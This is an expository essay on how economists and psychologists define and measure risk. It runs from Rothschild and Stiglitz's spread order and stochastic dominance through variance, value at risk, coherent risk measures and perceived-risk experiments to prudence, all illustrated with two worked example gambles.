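Rothschild and Stiglitz left open what happens when outcomes have no bounds, and expected the answer to be of little economic interest. The question is still open for gambles without a finite average. *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (2026) discusses outcomes that consist of two or more quantities, for which the order no longer guarantees that one gamble is another plus noise.

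### Gambles A and B

The spread order does not rank Gambles A and B. Gamble A loses 3 or gains 5 with equal probability, and Gamble B loses 1 with probability 7/8 or gains 15 with probability 1/8. Both have an average of 1, so the comparison is at least a fair one. Putting B in the place of Y gives:

| Target y | −1 | 5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall of A | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Average shortfall of B | 0 | 5.25 | 14 |
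| T(y) | −1 | 1.25 | 0 |

T is negative at first, because only A can produce a loss greater than 1. It then becomes positive, because B usually yields no gain. Since T changes sign, no series of spreads can turn either gamble into the other.

The theorem then implies that some risk averters prefer A and others prefer B. Both kinds exist among people with constant absolute risk aversion. A person whose absolute risk aversion is 0.1 prefers A, as the earlier table of certainty equivalents showed. At 0.2, the certainty equivalents are −0.45 for A and −0.36 for B, so the person would turn down either gamble but would choose B if forced to take one. The preference switches at an absolute risk aversion of about 0.17.

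Comparing the worst and best outcomes gives the same result more quickly. If two gambles have the same average, the riskier one in the spread order must have a worst outcome at least as bad as the other's and a best outcome at least as good. A's worst outcome is worse than B's, but B's best outcome is better than A's, so the order can't rank them.

The check also shows how easily the order fails to rank gambles. Suppose a gamble has an average of exactly 1 and pays very slightly more than 1, except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 3.01. Almost anyone would call it safer than A, but its worst outcome is 0.01 lower than A's, so the order doesn't rank this pair either. Hart calls stochastic dominance, the wider ranking that includes the spread order, "a very partial order" because it leaves most pairs of gambles unranked. A regulator comparing two pension funds usually couldn't use it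 to rank them.

Rothschild and Stiglitz knew that their order was partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs of gambles with the same average unranked. They also considered an order that would rank even fewer pairs. It would compare a gamble only with versions of itself that give some chance of receiving its average instead. They agreed with a referee that this order ranks too few gambles to be interesting. Variance, by contrast, ranks every pair with the same average.

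### Why variance drops out

A mean-preserving spread never lowers the variance. This follows from the theorem, because squared distance from the average is a convex function, the opposite of a concave one, and adding noise never lowers the average of a convex function. But a gamble with a higher variance than another is not always a mean-preserving spread of it. For example, B's variance is 28 and A's is 16, yet some risk averters prefer B.

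Rothschild and Stiglitz worked out whose preferences variance does describe. If a person's utility function is quadratic, u(x) = a + bx − cx² with c positive, then the expected utility of a gamble with average μ and variance σ² is

a + bμ − c(μ² + σ²).

Among people with concave utility functions, only those with quadratic utility always choose the gamble with the smaller variance when two gambles have the same average.

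A pair of gambles shows why. The first pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 3/4. The second pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4. Both have an average of 3 and a variance of 3. Someone who ranks gambles by variance must be indifferent between them, which requires

u(6) − 3u(4) + 3u(2) − u(0) = 0.

The same equation must hold for any four equally spaced amounts, and the only continuous functions that satisfy it everywhere are quadratics, including straight lines. Most people would probably care which gamble they got, because the first has a one-in-four chance of paying nothing, while the second never pays less than 2. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and other wealth of 1 values the first at 2.34 and the second at 2.71.

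Arrow's work had already cast doubt on quadratic utility. The economist James Tobin, who had done much to establish the analysis of investments by average and variance, suggested that this analysis might still be right if the gambles were similar enough. It is right for gambles that differ only by a shift and a uniform stretch. For example, among coin tosses between two amounts with the same average, the one with the greater variance is always riskier in the spread order. Losing 4 or gaining 6 is riskier than losing 3 or gaining 5 on either measure. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that it is not enough for two numbers to describe every gamble in a family. They constructed such a family in which an increase in variance, with the average held fixed, makes some risk averters better off.

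Tobin also complained that critics of the method "owe us more than demonstrations that it rests on restrictive assumptions". He wanted an alternative that could predict behaviour. Rothschild and Stiglitz took up the challenge in a companion paper in 1971, which showed, to many readers' surprise, that a risk-averse investor may rationally buy more of an asset when its return becomes riskier. The investor is still worse off, as the theorem requires. But how much to buy depends on the return multiplied by the utility of a little extra money at that return, and the theorem applies to this product only if it is a concave function of the return.

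### Stochastic dominance

Other economists were working on the same problem. Rasmusen mentions four overlapping papers from 1969 and 1970, and thinks everybody realised at about the same time that variance was a bad way to define risk. Two of the papers, Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969) and one by Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, came out before Rothschild and Stiglitz's. Both pairs linked the integral condition to the agreement of all risk averters, and their names are now attached to stochastic dominance, which also compares gambles with different averages.

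X has first-degree dominance over Y if F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x, so that X is never more likely than Y to pay x or less. Everyone who likes money then prefers X, whatever their attitude to risk. Adding 1 to both outcomes of A produces a gamble that dominates A in this way. The condition cannot rank different gambles that have the same average. When one distribution function never lies above the other, the difference between the averages is the area between the functions, so if the averages are equal, the gambles have the same distribution. The HET Website introduces second-degree dominance to solve this problem.

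For second-degree dominance, T(y) must never be negative, but it need not end at zero. Everyone who likes money and has a concave utility function then prefers X. This is the spread order again if the two gambles have equal averages. When the averages differ, Hart explains that we can get from the worse gamble to the better one by raising some payments and replacing some lotteries with their averages.

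A and B show how the two kinds combine. Neither dominates the other, but if we add a sure payment of about 1.43 to B, every risk averter who likes money prefers B. If we add 2 to A instead, they all prefer A.

Some of this is probably not about risk. Second-degree dominance ranks a sure 2 above a sure 1, although neither carries any risk. Hart says that one gamble is certainly less risky than another if it differs only by a smaller loss or a larger gain. For Rothschild and Stiglitz, adding 1 to both outcomes of A makes A better without changing its risk. The disagreement comes from the two meanings of "risk", since Hart uses the word for something close to possible harm and Rothschild and Stiglitz use it for spread.

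Second-degree dominance also does not rank a gamble against a doubled version of itself. Doubling A gives an even chance of losing 6 or gaining 10. Many people would call that riskier than A, but the average doubles too, so nearly risk-neutral people prefer the doubled gamble and very risk-averse people prefer A. Hart's later work begins from cases like this.

### Riskier for a particular person

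The 1970 order compares only gambles with the same average in money, and only a risk-neutral person considers all such gambles equally good. In *Increases in risk and in risk aversion* (1973), published in a journal the following year, Peter Diamond and Stiglitz defined a spread that instead leaves the expected utility of any person we choose unchanged.

Suppose the chosen person has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, and a gamble on their total wealth has 10 as one of its outcomes. Replacing that 10 with a coin toss between 5 and 20 makes no difference to this person, because √(5 × 20) = 10. The higher average exactly compensates them for the additional risk. Someone less risk-averse, with the utility function √w, likes the change, because the coin toss gives an average utility of 3.35 and the 10 gives 3.16. Someone more risk-averse, with the utility function −1/w, dislikes it, because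 the coin toss gives an average utility of −0.125 and the 10 gives −0.1.

Pratt's theorem explains why this happens in general. Suppose v is the chosen person's utility function, and outcomes are measured by v instead of money. A spread that leaves the person's expected utility fixed is then an ordinary mean-preserving spread. By Pratt's theorem, a more risk-averse person's utility function is a concave function of v, so by Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem that person dislikes the spread. Conversely, if someone dislikes every such spread, their utility function must be a concave function of v, and they are at least as risk-averse as the chosen person. Increases in risk and increases in risk aversion therefore correspond, and either could be used to define the other.

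This makes riskiness depend on whose utility function we use. The coin toss between 5 and 20 may be a compensated increase in risk over 10 for certain for one person but not for another. The spread order of 1970 is the special case in which the chosen person is risk-neutral. It leaves out any single person's taste for risk but keeps money as the scale. Grant and colleagues (2004) note that the new version no longer depends on averages but still needs probabilities.

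Jack Meyer extended the idea in 1975. Moss explains Meyer's definition in lecture notes also called *Increasing Risk*. Y is at least as risky as X if there is some person, however risk-averse, such that everyone more risk-averse than that person likes X at least as much as Y. Meyer showed that this definition ranks any two gambles whose distribution functions cross a finite number of times, whatever their averages. It also ranks A as riskier than B, because anyone whose absolute risk aversion is at least 0.22 at every level of wealth prefers B.

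Meyer's definition ranks almost all gambles because it depends only on the preferences of the most risk-averse people, who care above all about the worst outcome. A sufficiently risk-averse person would rather face an even chance of losing 3 than any chance of losing 3.01. By most people's standards, Meyer's definition therefore wrongly ranks the near-certain gamble, which has one chance in a million of losing 3.01, as riskier than A.

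## Risk as a single number computed from the probabilities, 1952–1999

The spread order leaves most pairs of gambles unranked, and Meyer's extension of it uses only the preferences of the most risk-averse people. A formula that turns a distribution into a single number ranks every pair of gambles without reference to anyone's preferences. Investors, banks and regulators have used such formulas since the 1950s, and psychologists have proposed several others. But the formulas rank Gambles A and B differently, so anyone who uses one has to justify choosing it over the others.

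### Variance and diversification

*Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz 1952) made variance the usual measure of risk in finance. Markowitz asked how an investor should divide money among securities. An investor who cared only about average return could never do better than to put everything into the security with the highest average. Markowitz rejected maximizing average return alone because people do diversify and are sensible to do so. He proposed instead that the investor treat a high average return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable.

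Gamble A shows why variance favours diversification. Suppose someone takes A and an independent copy of it, each at half stakes. The result is a loss of 3 with probability 1/4, a gain of 1 with probability 1/2 or a gain of 5 with probability 1/4. The average is still 1, but the variance falls from 16 to 8. If the two gambles always won and lost together, the variance would stay at 16. Markowitz thought sixty railway securities less well diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

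Markowitz gave only a short argument for calling variance risk. He observed that in most financial writing one could replace "risk" with "variance of return" and "little change of apparent meaning would result". He added that an investor who cared instead about the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, or about the standard deviation divided by the average, would still choose from the same set of portfolios. He therefore did not have to settle which of these numbers is risk.

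Markowitz restricted the rule to investment, not speculation. Someone who cares only about mean and variance, and dislikes variance, never accepts a fair bet, but someone who also cares about the average cubed deviation from the mean will accept some. That quantity is zero for Gamble A, whose outcomes lie equally far on either side of the mean, and 336 for Gamble B, because of its prize of 15. Variance counts this long upper tail as added risk.

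Markowitz's case for variance depends on preferences, since he recommended it to institutions that regard risk as bad and want to avoid gambling. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that, among risk averters, only people with quadratic utility always prefer the option with lower variance when averages are equal.

### Counting only the losses

Markowitz himself came to think that semi-variance fits the intuitive idea of risk better than variance does. Friedman and colleagues point to his 1959 book, which argues for semi-variance although it is harder to work with. Semi-variance is the average squared distance below the mean, with every outcome above the mean counted as zero. Gamble A has a semi-variance of ½ × 4² = 8, and Gamble B has ⅞ × 2² = 3.5. B has the larger variance only because of its prize, which semi-variance counts as zero, so B is less risky than A by this measure.

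Semi-variance still counts a small gain as bad if it is below the average. Three other measures count only outcomes below zero, and are therefore closer to the everyday sense of risk as possible harm:

- The probability of loss is 0.5 for A and 0.875 for B. According to Friedman and colleagues, ratings of short-term bonds rest mainly on this number.
- The expected loss is the probability of loss multiplied by the average size of a loss. It is ½ × 3 = 1.5 for A and ⅞ × 1 = 0.875 for B. Ratings of long-term bonds seem to rest mainly on it.
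- Value at risk is the largest loss that remains after one ignores the very worst cases, up to some chosen probability. At a confidence level of 95%, it is the loss at the fifth percentile of the distribution, or zero if that percentile is a gain. It is 3 for A and 1 for B.

| Measure | Gamble A | Gamble B | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 16 | 28 | B |
| Semi-variance below the average | 8 | 3.5 | A |
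| Probability of loss | 0.5 | 0.875 | B |
| Expected loss | 1.5 | 0.875 | A |
| Value at risk, 95% | 3 | 1 | A |

Probability of loss and expected loss both concern harm, but they rank the gambles differently, so the split between measures also doesn't follow the distinction between risk as spread and risk as harm. Friedman and colleagues find that expected loss and standard deviation often rank other gambles differently too.

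Value at risk can also ignore a very large loss if its probability is small enough, as Aumann and Serrano illustrate with two gambles. One loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.04, loses $1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise gains $100,000. The other loses $1 with probability 0.06 and otherwise gains $100,000. Both have a value at risk of $1 at the 95% level, but at the 96.5% level the first has a value at risk of $1,000,000. Nobody has shown which level is correct. According to Friedman and colleagues, some practitioners like 98% because a 2% chance corresponds roughly to the worst week of a year.

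Most of these measures belong to one family. Brachinger and Weber (1997), in *Risk as a primitive*, a survey of the field, credit the economist Bernell Stone with showing this, and describe a simple version that Peter Fishburn proposed in 1977. Choose a target t, raise each shortfall from t to some power α, and take the average:

risk = average of (t − x)^α over the outcomes x below t, with other outcomes counted as zero.

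If the target is zero, a power α of 0 gives the probability of loss, a power of 1 gives the expected loss, and a power of 2 gives a semi-variance around zero. The formula gives ½ × 3^α for Gamble A and ⅞ for Gamble B, whatever the power. B is therefore riskier when α is below about 0.51, and A is riskier when α is above that. A high power makes one large loss count for more than many small ones. Brachinger and Weber interpret α as describing the decision-maker's attitude to risk, so in this family of measures, whether A or B is riskier depends on a person's taste.

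### Riskier, although sure to pay more

Critics object that adding a sure gain to a gamble does not lower its variance, even if the gamble can then no longer result in a loss. Entropy, which some writers have also proposed as a measure of risk, depends only on the probabilities of the amounts. It is 1 for A and 0.54 for B, and would stay the same if every amount were a million times larger.

Aumann and Serrano show that dividing the standard deviation by the average can fail in a worse way, though it seems like a remedy because a higher average then lowers the risk. The ratio is the reciprocal of the Sharpe ratio, which investors commonly use to judge portfolios. Let g be a gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.02 and gains 1 with probability 0.98. Let h be the same gamble, except that whenever g pays 1, a fair coin decides whether h pays 1 or 2.

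| | Average | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| h | 1.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The ratio makes h the riskier gamble, although h never pays less than g. If we add one cent to every outcome of h, it is certain to pay more than g, and its ratio is still about 0.42.

Someone who uses "risk" to mean spread can accept the result, because the outcomes of h are further apart. Aumann and Serrano reject it because they have in mind people who dislike risk, and such people could not regard a gamble as riskier if it is sure to yield more. That argument relies on preferences, if only the preference for more money. If preferences are ruled out entirely, the formula has to be chosen on some other basis, and regulators and psychologists have each suggested one.

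### The regulators' answer: how much capital to hold

A regulator can define the risk of a position as the amount of money its holder must set aside to make it acceptable. A risk of 3 means that the holder needs 3 more in safe cash, and a negative risk means that some cash could be withdrawn. Because the measure is used to set this amount, it no longer has to match anyone's feeling about danger. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) traces the modern theory of such measures to *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which examined the rules that exchanges and American securities regulators were using.

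Artzner and colleagues call a measure coherent if it has four properties. Each of them excludes some familiar formula.

Under monotonicity, a position that never pays less than another is not riskier. Variance and the standard deviation violate this condition. A free ticket that pays 100 or nothing on a coin toss has a standard deviation of 50, while having no ticket has a standard deviation of zero.

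*Translation invariance* means that adding a sure amount to a position lowers its risk by exactly that amount. The property follows from measuring risk in cash, and it rules out expected loss, which falls only from 1.5 to 1 if we add 1 to both outcomes of A. Value at risk falls by 1, from 3 to 2, and has the property in general if we let it go below zero.

Positive homogeneity requires that doubling a position doubles its risk. Doubling A quadruples its variance and leaves its probability of loss unchanged, so neither measure meets this requirement.

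Subadditivity means that the risk of two positions held together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks. Without it, a bank could reduce the capital it must hold by splitting into two companies.

Value at risk is not subadditive, meaning that the value at risk of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the values at risk of its parts. A loan that earns 5 with probability 0.96 and loses 100 with probability 0.04 has a value at risk of zero at the 95% level, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. If a bank makes two such loans to independent borrowers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96², or nearly 8%, so the fifth percentile is a loss of 95. The two loans together therefore need 95 in capital, though each alone needs none. If the bank instead lends the same total to one borrower, the value at risk is still zero. A capital requirement based on value at risk thus rewards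 the bank for concentrating its lending, which is the opposite of what Markowitz wanted from a measure of risk.

Many measures have all four properties. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure can be computed from scenarios: the regulator chooses a set of possible probability assignments, computes the average loss under each, and takes the largest. If the set contains only the stated probabilities, the risk is minus the gamble's average, which is −1 for both A and B. If the set contains every possible assignment, the risk is the largest possible loss, which is 3 for A and 1 for B. By that measure, the gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 3.01 is riskier than A, which is the same result as Meyer's and just as hard to accept.

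Intermediate sets of scenarios can rank A and B differently. Suppose the regulator considers every scenario in which no outcome becomes more than k times as likely as stated. With k = 1.2, A's chance of loss can rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The average result is then a gain of 0.2, so A's risk is −0.2. B's chance of loss can rise from 0.875 to certainty, so its risk is 1, and B is riskier than A. With k = 2, both losses can become certain, so A's risk is 3 and B's is 1, and A is riskier. The ranking changes at k = 1.5.

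The regulators' answer therefore rules out some measures of risk but does not single one out. Capital requirements justify each of the four properties without relying on how investors feel about risk. But someone must still choose the scenarios, and a cautious regulator will choose more severe ones than a relaxed regulator. The resulting number is the same for every investor because it reflects the regulator's caution instead of theirs. Föllmer and Weber note that the theory of risk measures has strong connections with the theory of preferences, as one would expect if choosing scenarios expresses an attitude to risk.

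### The psychologists' answer: ask people

From the late 1960s, psychologists, beginning with Clyde Coombs, explained a person's preference for a gamble by its average and by how risky the person perceives it to be. Weber, Anderson and Birnbaum (1992) point out that Coombs's theory uses human judgment to measure risk, whereas Markowitz had treated risk as a property of the gamble itself. Researchers ask people which of two gambles is riskier, or how risky each one is, which is a separate question from which gamble they would rather have. They then look for a formula that reproduces the answers.

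In 1970, Alexander Pollatsek and Amos Tversky derived such a formula from conditions on people's judgments. One of the conditions is that if X is riskier than Y, it remains riskier after one adds the same independent gamble to both. Their result was

risk = θ × variance − (1 − θ) × average,

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. A single judgment is enough to find it. Suppose someone considers Gamble A exactly as risky as a coin toss to win or lose 3, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 9. Then 16θ − (1 − θ) = 9θ, so θ is 1/8. For this person the risk of A is 9/8 and the risk of B is 21/8. Since A and B have the same average, B is riskier for anyone with a positive θ.

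Coombs and J. N. Bowen refuted the formula a year later. They altered gambles without changing the average or the variance, and found that people's judgments of risk still varied systematically with skewness, that is, with whether the long tail of the distribution lay among the gains or the losses. Rothschild and Stiglitz had used a pair of gambles of this kind to argue against variance as a measure of risk, but they considered what risk averters would choose, while Coombs and Bowen studied what people call risky.

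R. Duncan Luce took a new approach in 1980, asking how perceived risk changes when every amount in a gamble is multiplied by the same factor. The risk might grow by a fixed amount or in a fixed proportion. Luce combined each possibility with two ways of averaging over a distribution and obtained four formulas. Two of them, including one equivalent to entropy, give the same risk when a constant is added to every outcome. Experiments ruled these out by showing that people see less risk when every outcome improves. A third formula, which uses the logarithm of the amounts, failed because it goes to minus infinity as the stakes shrink to zero. The fourth averages a power of the amounts and weights gains and losses separately.

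In *Some extensions of Luce's measures of risk* (1987), Rakesh Sarin started from the effect of adding a constant to every outcome. If this always multiplies the risk by a factor that depends only on the constant, and if risk is an average over outcomes, then risk must be proportional to the average of exp(−cx), where x is the outcome and c is most plausibly positive. With c = 0.1, this average is 0.978 for A and 0.995 for B, so B is riskier. With c = 1, it is 10.0 for A and 2.4 for B, so A is riskier.

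These rankings switch at about 0.17, which is also the absolute risk aversion at which the preference between A and B switched. Apart from its sign, Sarin's formula is the expected utility of a person with constant absolute risk aversion, so it ranks gambles by risk in the reverse order of that person's preferences. Sarin derived it from assumptions about perceived risk alone, yet it contains the utility function that the psychologists had hoped to do without. Scaling up a gamble can also lower its measured risk, although Brachinger and Weber assert that it always raises it. In Aumann and Serrano's counterexample, doubling a gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.01 and gains 2 with probability 0.99 lowers its risk from 0.16 to 0.09.

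### Ten students and thirty gambles

*An Axiomatic Theory of Conjoint, Expected Risk* (Luce and Weber, 1986) reports an experiment by the psychologist Elke Weber that tested whether judgments of risk are more than the reverse of preferences. On four occasions, ten students, five men and five women, rated the risk of 30 gambles by marking a point on a line. Weber made all the gambles from a single one by changing its skewness (five levels), adding a constant (two levels) and scaling the amounts (three levels). The outcomes ranged from a loss of $8.40 to a gain of $8.40.

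Luce and Weber fitted three formulas to each student's ratings. One was Pollatsek and Tversky's. Another, suggested by John Payne, used separate features of a gamble. The third was their own extension of Luce's surviving formula:

risk = P(gain) × (a + b × average of gain^k) + P(loss) × (a′ + b′ × average of loss^k′),

where the averages cover only the gains or only the losses, and the letters a, b and k, with their primed counterparts, are numbers fitted to each student.

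| Formula | Numbers to fit | Share of variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| Payne's features | 4 | 24% to 55% |
| Variance and average | 2 | 34% to 72% |
| Luce and Weber's | 6 | 45% to 82% |

Luce and Weber's formula fit best for all ten students. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula with six adjustable numbers can fit thirty ratings fairly closely even if it is wrong. The fitted values also contradict one of the formula's axioms, which requires that larger stakes make a gamble riskier even if it can only win. For all ten students, the fitted formula makes larger gains less risky. Later experiments by Weber and Bottom, in *Axiomatic measures of perceived risk*, cast doubt on another assumption, that the risk of a mixture of gambles is the average of their risks.

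The students also rated how much they liked each gamble. Their ratings of risk and of preference had correlations between −0.62 and −0.87, so they generally preferred the gambles they considered less risky. Luce and Weber argue that the two judgments are nevertheless distinct. Their formula explained 8 to 17 percentage points less of the variation in preferences than in risk. In addition, a gain's effect on preference was roughly proportional to its size, whereas a gain ten times as large had at most twice the effect on judged risk. The evidence supports a difference, though a modest one, since the preference ratings account for between 38% and 76% of the variation in the risk ratings.

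On this approach, the way people use the word "risk" determines the formula. Brachinger and Weber write that it is "peoples' perception which ultimately determines the definition of risk". Because the definition refers to judgments rather than choices, it is in one sense preference-free. But Brachinger and Weber also call risk inherently subjective, because what counts as a loss, and how much it matters, differs from person to person. They therefore give up the objective measure that Aumann and Serrano wanted. Pollatsek and Tversky's θ and all six of Luce and Weber's numbers are parameters of the person judging the gamble.

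A judgment of risk may also contain a preference, because someone who calls a gamble risky has to decide which outcomes are bad and how bad. Fishburn's theory of risk as probable loss gives zero risk to any gamble with no possible loss, and Luce and Weber met people who were sure that gains have nothing to do with risk. But the ten students' ratings did depend on the gains. Luce and Weber suggest that a person who hopes for a particular amount may see risk in a gamble that pays less, even if it never produces a loss.

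All ten fitted formulas rank Gamble B as riskier than Gamble A, whatever the unit of money, mainly because B loses so often. But a regulator who set capital by value at risk at the 95% level would require three times as much capital for A as for B.

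## "Risk is what risk-averters hate": the charge of circularity, 1987

The formulas for risk give conflicting answers about Gambles A and B, and there is no arithmetical reason to trust one over another. Economists can choose between them by asking which features of a gamble put off people who dislike risk. Machina and Rothschild summed up this idea as "risk is what risk-averters hate" in "Risk", a 1987 essay for a dictionary of economics. Aumann and Serrano followed the same principle when they set out to measure "that aspect of a gamble to which a risk-averter is averse".

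Two of the measures of dispersion that Aumann and Serrano take from the essay show how useful such a principle can be. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the outcomes from their mean, which is 4 for Gamble A and 3.5 for Gamble B. The interquartile range is the gap between the outcomes a quarter and three quarters of the way up the distribution, which is 8 for A and 0 for B. A is riskier by both measures, but B is riskier by variance.

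Machina and Rothschild's line can eliminate one of the three, the interquartile range. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 30 with equal probability. We replace the 10 with a gamble that pays 11 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, and the 30 with one that pays 29 nine times in ten and 39 otherwise. Both replacements are mean-preserving spreads, so no risk averter welcomes the change. Yet the interquartile range falls from 20 to 18, so it doesn't measure what risk averters hate.

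Defining risk as what risk averters hate works only if we already know who the risk averters are. If they are the people who hate risk, the definition is circular.

### Two circles

The circularity in the definitions, which concerns only what the two terms mean, is easy to confuse with a circularity in explanations. Suppose Ida refuses Gamble A. An economist infers that she is risk-averse, and then explains her refusal by her risk aversion. Better definitions would not help, because the economist has used the same refusal both as the evidence and as the thing to explain. Critics since 2000 have made this complaint.

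The reply to that second charge is that each term can be defined without the other. Weak risk aversion can be defined without ranking gambles by risk, and the integral conditions define the spread order without reference to people's preferences.

Risk-averters can also be defined by the insurance they are willing to buy. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005), in *Putting Risk in Its Proper Place*, remark that several economists asked to define risk aversion would probably give several answers, such as a concave utility function or a dislike of mean-preserving spreads. They thought it unlikely that anyone would define it as a readiness to buy full insurance at a fair price. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* has since done almost exactly that. It characterises weak risk aversion by a readiness to take full insurance on fair terms, and strong risk aversion by a readiness to take partial insurance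 on such terms. For example, someone who holds Gamble A and insures it fully on fair terms ends up with 1 for certain, while someone who insures half of it ends up with a coin toss between −1 and 3.

Once risk and risk aversion are defined separately, Machina and Rothschild's line becomes a theorem about people who maximise expected utility. Those who always like a gamble's average at least as well as the gamble are exactly those who never prefer a mean-preserving spread of a gamble to the gamble itself. Unlike a definition, this claim could have been false, and it is false if variance replaces the spread order, because a person whose absolute risk aversion is 0.2 prefers B to A although B has the greater variance.

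The reply assumes that a sure sum carries less risk than a gamble, which few people would dispute. It also uses averages, which need a scale. Yonatan Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, looks for a definition that uses only a person's order of preference and no numerical amounts. (He is not the Aumann of Aumann and Serrano.) The two definitions he explores agree with Arrow and Pratt's only if one measures outcomes on the appropriate scale, which in general is not money.

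### From people to rankings and back

The definitions are therefore not circular, but the charge still partly applies to the reason for calling the spread order a ranking by risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote that if every risk averter prefers X to Y, and the averages are equal, "surely it is reasonable to say that X is less risky than Y". This justification relies on the preferences of one group of people, risk averters, and a different group might have produced a different ranking.

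We can make the dependence exact. Any group of people who maximise expected utility determines a ranking of gambles by risk, in which Y is at least as risky as X if the two have the same average and everyone in the group likes X at least as well as Y. Conversely, any ranking by risk determines a group, consisting of everyone who never prefers the riskier of two ranked gambles.

Adding people to a group can't increase the number of pairs it ranks, since more people have to agree. The back-and-forth therefore stops almost immediately. Suppose a group forms its ranking and then admits everyone who respects that ranking. The enlarged group can't rank more pairs than before, because it includes all the original members, and it can't rank fewer, because the newcomers agree about every ranked pair. So the ranking stays the same, and from then on the group and the ranking determine each other.

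Every group we could start from leads to such a matching pair, and some of these pairs are absurd. If the group is everyone with a convex utility function, its members like a gamble at least as well as getting its average for certain. Ranking risk by their preferences therefore reverses the spread order and makes sure sums the riskiest options. If we called these people "risk averters", Machina and Rothschild's line would be true of them.

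The assumption that a sure sum is less risky than any gamble with the same average excludes this pair, and it is enough to generate the spread order. The people who respect it never prefer a gamble to its average. Among people who maximise expected utility, these are the ones with concave utility functions. By Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem, the comparisons they all agree on make up the spread order. An assumption that compares gambles only with sure sums therefore leads to a ranking that also compares gambles with one another.

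Only people with concave utility functions dislike every mean-preserving spread. Anyone else prefers some fair gamble to a sure amount equal to its mean, and that gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the sure amount. Rothschild and Stiglitz also show that if a person's utility function is concave in some places and convex in others, like Friedman and Savage's, there are three gambles of increasing risk of which the person likes the middle one best. We therefore can't class this person as either an averter or a lover of risk.

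### Smaller groups and finer rankings

So far the group has included everyone who satisfies the assumption about sure sums. Economists sometimes have reason to use a smaller group, which changes the ranking.

Suppose we define risk using only the preferences of people with concave quadratic utility. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that these people always prefer the smaller variance when two gambles have the same average, and that no other risk averters always do. The group's ranking by risk is therefore the ranking by variance. Anyone who takes variance to be risk must leave out Bernoulli, whose utility is logarithmic and who would sometimes choose the gamble with the greater variance.

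A less drastic restriction is to admit people with a concave utility function whose third derivative is never negative, so the curve never bends more sharply as wealth rises. This group is worth considering because it includes everyone who fits Arrow's expectation that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger point out that falling absolute risk aversion requires u‴ to be at least (u″)²/u′, which is never negative for someone who likes money.

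The ranking on which this group agrees has a simple form. For two gambles with the same average, Y is at least as risky as X if Y's average squared shortfall from every target is at least as large as X's. The spread order makes the same comparison with plain shortfalls. To see why squares appear, let b be the highest possible outcome and expand the utility function backwards from b with Taylor's theorem:

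u(x) = straight line − ½|u″(b)|(b − x)² − ½∫ u‴(y) max(y − x, 0)² dy,

where the integral runs over all targets y up to b. The straight line contributes the same to both gambles, since their averages are equal. Everything else is a squared shortfall multiplied by a number that is never negative. If Y has the larger average squared shortfall from every target, then everyone in the group must like X at least as well. In the other direction, the function −max(y − x, 0)² itself belongs to the group, on the borderline, because its second derivative is −2 below the target and 0 above it. The group can therefore agree only if no target gives X the larger squared shortfall.

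The two gambles Rothschild and Stiglitz used to argue against variance show what the group adds. The low-tail gamble pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 4 otherwise, while the high-tail gamble pays 6 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise. They have the same average and variance, and the spread order does not rank them.

| Target | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared shortfall of the low-tail gamble | 1 | 4 | 12 |
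| Average squared shortfall of the high-tail gamble | 0 | 3 | 12 |

The low-tail gamble has the larger squared shortfall at every target below 6, including those between the columns, and from 6 upwards the two are equal. Everyone in the group therefore regards it as at least as risky as the high-tail gamble. The two are equal at high targets because, when the target lies above every outcome, the average squared shortfall is the variance plus a constant. Comparing variances is therefore the same test at a single high target.

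Quadratic functions have a third derivative of zero, so the three groups are nested. As expected, people with quadratic utility agree on how to rank every pair of gambles with equal averages, people whose utility functions have a third derivative that is never negative agree on fewer pairs, and risk averters as a whole agree on the fewest.

### Prudence and risks of higher degree

A condition on a third derivative is hard to picture, and it seems an odd requirement for a risk averter. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger replace it with a choice between simple gambles. Suppose a coin toss leaves you with 4 or 2. You must also take a fair gamble to win or lose 2, but you can choose whether to take it when you have 4 or when you have 2. A person is prudent in Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's sense if they take the gamble with the better outcome for every level of wealth, sure loss and fair gamble. The economist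 Miles Kimball coined the term in 1990.

Attaching the gamble to the 4 gives a three-quarters chance of 2 and a one-quarter chance of 6, which is the high-tail gamble. Attaching it to the 2 gives the low-tail gamble. The pair that serves as a counterexample to variance as a measure of risk therefore also tests for prudence.

Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger prove the link with the third derivative by measuring the pain that a fair gamble z causes at wealth x, as a change in expected utility:

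w(x) = E[u(x + z)] − u(x).

For a risk averter, w is never positive. The prudent choice means that the gamble causes no greater loss of utility as wealth rises, so w′(x) = E[u′(x + z)] − u′(x) is never negative. This holds for every fair gamble exactly when u′ is convex, that is, when u‴ is never negative. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and other wealth of 1 loses 0.09 units of utility by attaching the gamble to the 4 and 0.29 by attaching it to the 2. Prudence also explains why people with uncertain future incomes save more, since savings leave them better able to bear the uncertainty.

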